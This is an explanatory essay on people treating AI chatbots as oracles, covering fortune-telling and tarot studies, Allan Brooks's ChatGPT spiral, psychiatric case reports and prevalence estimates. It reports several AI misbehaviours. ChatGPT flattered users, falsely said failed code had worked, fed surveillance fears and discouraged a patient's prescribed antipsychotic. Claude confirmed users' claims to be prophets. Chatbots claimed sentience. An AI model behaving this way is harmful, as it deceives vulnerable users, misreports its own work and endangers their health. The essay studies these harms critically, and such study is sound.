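Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, interviewed 22 people in China who had used AI for fortune-telling, and studied 1,842 posts and comments from online communities. The participants used general chatbots and specialized apps for tarot, astrology, face reading and BaZi, a Chinese method based on a person's time of birth. The practice had spread quickly, and in February 2025 alone, more than 2 million WeChat posts mentioned "DeepSeek Divination", named after the Chinese chatbot.

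How seriously people took a reading depended on why they wanted it. They gave five reasons: amusement, comfort, small decisions, big decisions, and curiosity about how AI compares with a human fortune-teller. Those who wanted amusement or comfort accepted the results most readily, and one let the AI pick a lucky food for the day. People facing big decisions were more cautious and usually treated the reading as one more opinion, although one went back to the AI to confirm a choice already made.

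Some participants repeated a question until they liked the answer. A 52-year-old business owner said, "I just make it tell again and again until I'm happy with it." If each reading has an even chance of being favorable, he has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of getting at least one favorable reading in five tries, so the one he stops at is no evidence about his future. Unlike a mathematician with a proof checker, he can judge each result only by whether he likes it. But he has hardly accepted the AI's authority if he rejects every reading he dislikes, and he may learn what he was hoping for by repeating the question.

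Other users can also make a reading more convincing. On the fortune-telling app Cece, one person wrote in response to a favorable horoscope that they would pass an exam, and others wrote that they would pass theirs. Ling and colleagues think such exchanges strengthen belief. The exchanges may also attract mainly people the horoscope suits, since others have less reason to reply.

Several participants worried that AI would answer questions a responsible fortune-teller would refuse, such as those about life and death. One said that some older fortune-tellers won't read for anyone under 20. However, a user in one community complained that ChatGPT had said it couldn't tell fortunes and had offered "believe in yourself" advice instead.

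### Tarot readers who want to keep the ambiguity

In a tarot reading, someone asks a question, draws cards, and works out how their symbols might apply. The draw is random, so any insight has to come from the interpretation. Prock, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretive Cultures*, interviewed 12 tarot practitioners in North America who used AI. Most of them tried to interpret the cards themselves before asking the AI.

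Explaining this order, six of the 12 said they worried that relying on AI would weaken their intuition, and one said that going straight to the AI meant missing the moment of working out the meaning for oneself. Three let the AI do all the interpreting before they looked closely at the cards. One of them compared combining several cards to doing sudoku in her head, and was glad not to have to do it.

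Several participants used AI but made the choice themselves. One woman asked ChatGPT for three interpretations and considered whether one she wouldn't have thought of fitted best. Under the scheme Cheng and colleagues used for the logs, that isn't an oracle request, because she was asking for material to think with. Another participant asked about possible blind spots, because ChatGPT "can be a little bit of a yes man". A third treated the AI "not as a deciding party, but simply as an opinion".

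Others came closer to treating the chatbot as an oracle. One man expected an unbiased response and "a very sound judgment". Another participant sometimes preferred ChatGPT to friends because friends would be nicer, although ChatGPT is prone to flattery. Prock and colleagues recommend that designers offer several interpretations and leave some ambiguity for the user to resolve.

These interviews show that people can consult an oracle reflectively, and the Chinese study shows that they can do it with little belief. Neither shows how common this is. The tarot participants were practitioners who enjoyed interpreting cards, and Prock and colleagues point out that people who only want an answer might use AI quite differently. Recruiting was also difficult because many tarot communities dislike AI, and 70% of the forum moderators who replied to the researchers refused to let them advertise the study.

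### Curses, spirits and religious chatbots

In a TikTok trend, people ask ChatGPT, "What is my curse?" Like Tom Morgan's prompt, the question assumes there is something to reveal. A reply such as "You give more than you get back" would suit many people, as Barnum statements do. The wording of the question alone doesn't show whether someone is asking as a joke, as a starting point for reflection or in earnest.

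Religious uses, such as the "godbots" that Keane and Shapiro discuss, can involve a stronger claim to authority. Ling and colleagues cite research on people who attributed spiritual authority to machines such as Mindar, a robotic Buddhist priest. One of the tarot readers was working on a theory that a spirit could be connected to ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

Sharma and colleagues found a group of conversations in which users told Claude that they themselves were prophets, shamans or God, and Claude answered with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "THIS IS REAL". The users' claims grew as Claude affirmed them. Across all the conversations with at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, the most common mechanism was Claude flattering users by agreeing with what they already thought. Invented information and divination, such as tarot, were less common. The apparent revelations had therefore often started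 with the user, as critics who speak of projection would expect.

### Allan Brooks's mathematical breakthrough

The case of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, is unusually well documented because he gave The New York Times his entire ChatGPT history. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reprints the newspaper's account. Over 21 days in May 2025, Brooks spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT, which wrote more than a million words in response to his 90,000.

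Brooks already trusted ChatGPT, which he had used for recipes and for advice during his divorce. "I always felt like it was right," he said. After his son showed him a video about pi, he asked ChatGPT for a simple explanation of the number. The conversation moved on to physics, and Brooks remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thought the replies changed at this point from mostly accurate to flattering.

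By midnight ChatGPT was calling Brooks's vague idea about time and mathematics "revolutionary". He hadn't finished high school and was skeptical, so he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

Over the next few days the idea became a theory, which ChatGPT named "Chronoarithmics". Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs that were supposed to break the encryption protecting global payments. The programs failed, but ChatGPT reported that they had worked. If Brooks could break encryption, the world's computer systems were in danger, so ChatGPT told him to warn people. It drafted the messages, which he sent to security experts and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency.

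Only one person replied, a mathematician at a federal agency, who asked for proof. ChatGPT said the others were silent because Brooks's findings were so serious, and that surveillance by at least one security agency "is now probable". This gave Brooks another reason to believe the theory, when the silence should have made him doubt it. He was skipping meals, sleeping little and smoking more cannabis. His friends were worried, but some were also excited, and one told him he might be onto something.

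Eventually Brooks described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT, and after a long exchange it replied that the story was false. The reporters consulted the mathematician Terence Tao, who was not persuaded by the formulas or the programs and said they mixed up the technical and informal meanings of the same words.

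The reporters gave excerpts from the middle of the conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4, and both affirmed the breakthrough, much as ChatGPT had. When Gemini seemed to be the better model, it had the advantage of receiving the whole story at once, with no earlier replies to build on. These results fit the experiment in which a long conversation about chakras changed Gemma's answers on that subject.

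Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. Suppose he began by thinking the odds were 1 to 1,000 that his theory was right, and took each reassurance as weak new evidence that multiplied the odds by 1.1. After 50 reassurances, the odds would have risen by a factor of

1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117

which brings the probability to about 10%. But if ChatGPT would have reassured him whether or not the theory was right, each reply should have multiplied the odds by 1, and 50 of them should have left him where he started. One question to a source that hadn't taken part in the conversation was worth more than all of them.

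### The feedback loop between user and chatbot

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe a process that would explain much of this:

1. A user tells the chatbot something they half believe.
2. The chatbot, which tends to agree and to adapt to the conversation, affirms it fluently and confidently.
3. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and becomes surer.
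4. The user's next message expresses the stronger belief. It becomes part of the chatbot's input and makes further agreement more likely.

The user may also grow attached to the chatbot and see less of other people, who might have objected. Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be more dangerous for people with certain mental illnesses. People with psychosis, for example, often form confident beliefs on little evidence.

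The title refers to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that in the classic cases a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone who isn't psychotic, and that a chatbot can't be psychotic. This is a fair criticism of the name, but the loop requires only that the chatbot's replies follow the user's beliefs and that the user's beliefs follow the replies.

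To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some level of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Over ten turns, each side's paranoia increased the other's. The simulation shows how readily this model adapts to a paranoid user, but because no people took part, it can't show how a person's beliefs would change.

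Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, used a Gemini model to label 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Conversations tended to continue much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

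These logs are consistent with the feedback loop, but Moore and colleagues had no comparison group. Many participants came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. To find out whether sycophancy distinguishes harmful conversations from harmless ones, they would need logs from people who talked to chatbots for just as long without being harmed.

### Psychiatric cases and the question of cause

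Psychiatrists have begun to publish cases of what the press calls "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis. According to the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, people in reported cases often start by using the chatbot for practical tasks and move on to personal questions, after which its flattery begins to reinforce their beliefs.

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a student in his twenties who started using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis, then asked it for advice on self-development. Within eight weeks he believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a stock market prediction method that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He wrote to politicians and eventually entered a psychiatric ward. Seven months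 after leaving the ward, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

Østergaard considers this case evidence that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The student had no personal or family history of mental illness, and doctors found no drug use or physical disorder. That rules out several other explanations, but anyone having a first manic episode has no history of mania, and nobody can know whether he would have become ill without ChatGPT. Early mania could also have caused him to use it so intensely.

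In other cases the competing explanations are stronger. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause, but the transcript he gave them shows what ChatGPT contributed once he was unwell. When he asked if he had "completed life", it replied that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it said that people with mania usually lose insight and praised him for checking, which made his question seem like evidence that he was well.

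He also asked whether its answers were correct, and ChatGPT told him they were "correct for your situation". It gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, but it discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed. He cited advice from a chatbot when he refused the drug in the emergency department. So the evidence that ChatGPT interfered with his treatment is stronger than the evidence that it made him ill. After recovering, he recalled that he had ignored his family, friends and doctors. He also put the same prompt into a different model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor.

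Case reports differ in whether the delusion or the chatbot use came first. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who already believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a "mission". He began spending most evenings with a chatbot only after treatment had started, so the chatbot can't have caused the original delusion, though it might have slowed his recovery. Aquilina's *Digital Echo Chambers* (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot in the three months before she came to the hospital. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also arrived with a fever, confusion and total insomnia, so doctors had to investigate physical causes.

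### Estimates of how common this is

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures from their own users. They look similar but count different things:

| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week | about 0.07% |
| The same | Messages with such signs | about 0.01% |
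| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations in which Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information | 0.076% |
| The same | Conversations with signs that a user had taken on a distorted belief | 0.048% |

OpenAI's 0.07% describes users' mental state, regardless of what ChatGPT said to them. It amounts to about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Among 800 million people, some will be psychotic or manic whether or not they use a chatbot, so the figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Sharma and colleagues' 0.076% is a measure of Claude's behavior and includes fabrications that have nothing to do with mental illness.

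Rare conditions are also hard to count accurately, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 100 people in a million have a condition, and a test detects 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 people who have the condition and about 1,000 who don't. A small change in the rate of false alarms would greatly change the estimate.

Medical records avoid some of these problems because clinicians have examined the patients. After seeing more patients with delusions related to AI, clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that such cases were rare overall. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the cases found involved patients in their first episode of psychosis.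 The search could miss cases, because a chatbot appears in the records only if someone mentioned it and a clinician wrote it down.

None of these sources shows how many people became delusional who would otherwise have stayed well. Estimating that number would take a study that followed similar people with different levels of chatbot use and recorded who was already becoming ill when their use increased.

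### How clinicians and companies have responded

Clinicians disagree about whether Brooks was psychotic. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without trouble. His therapist, who began seeing him after the delusion had ended, did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional. If the therapist is right, a person can come to believe a chatbot's false revelation without being mentally ill.

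There is more agreement about precautions. Vasan wants chatbots to interrupt very long conversations and remind users that the chatbot is not superhuman. Shah and Morrin recommend that clinicians ask patients which chatbots they use and what for. Their own patient's care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". Dohnány and colleagues propose a central system for reporting harm from chatbots, modeled on Britain's system for reporting drug side effects. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) describes psychologists pressing for safeguards for vulnerable users.

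Moore and colleagues note that two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included delusions and suicide. The next month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The lawsuits' allegations are claims for the courts to test and do not establish what caused the harm.

After Brooks's case became public, Anthropic said it was working to make Claude treat users' theories critically and express concern when it detects grandiose thoughts. Google pointed to a page warning that Gemini can favor plausible text over accurate text. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had consulted more than 170 clinicians and trained ChatGPT not to affirm ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress. In its example, a user says aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and ChatGPT replies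 that no outside force can do that, then suggests talking to a professional or a friend.

In difficult test conversations about mental health, OpenAI's clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, the model that Shah and Morrin's patient had used. OpenAI chose the tests and defined what counted as desirable, and clinicians judging the same response agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. The tests also measured only the models' responses, so they can't show how many users the update kept from becoming deluded.
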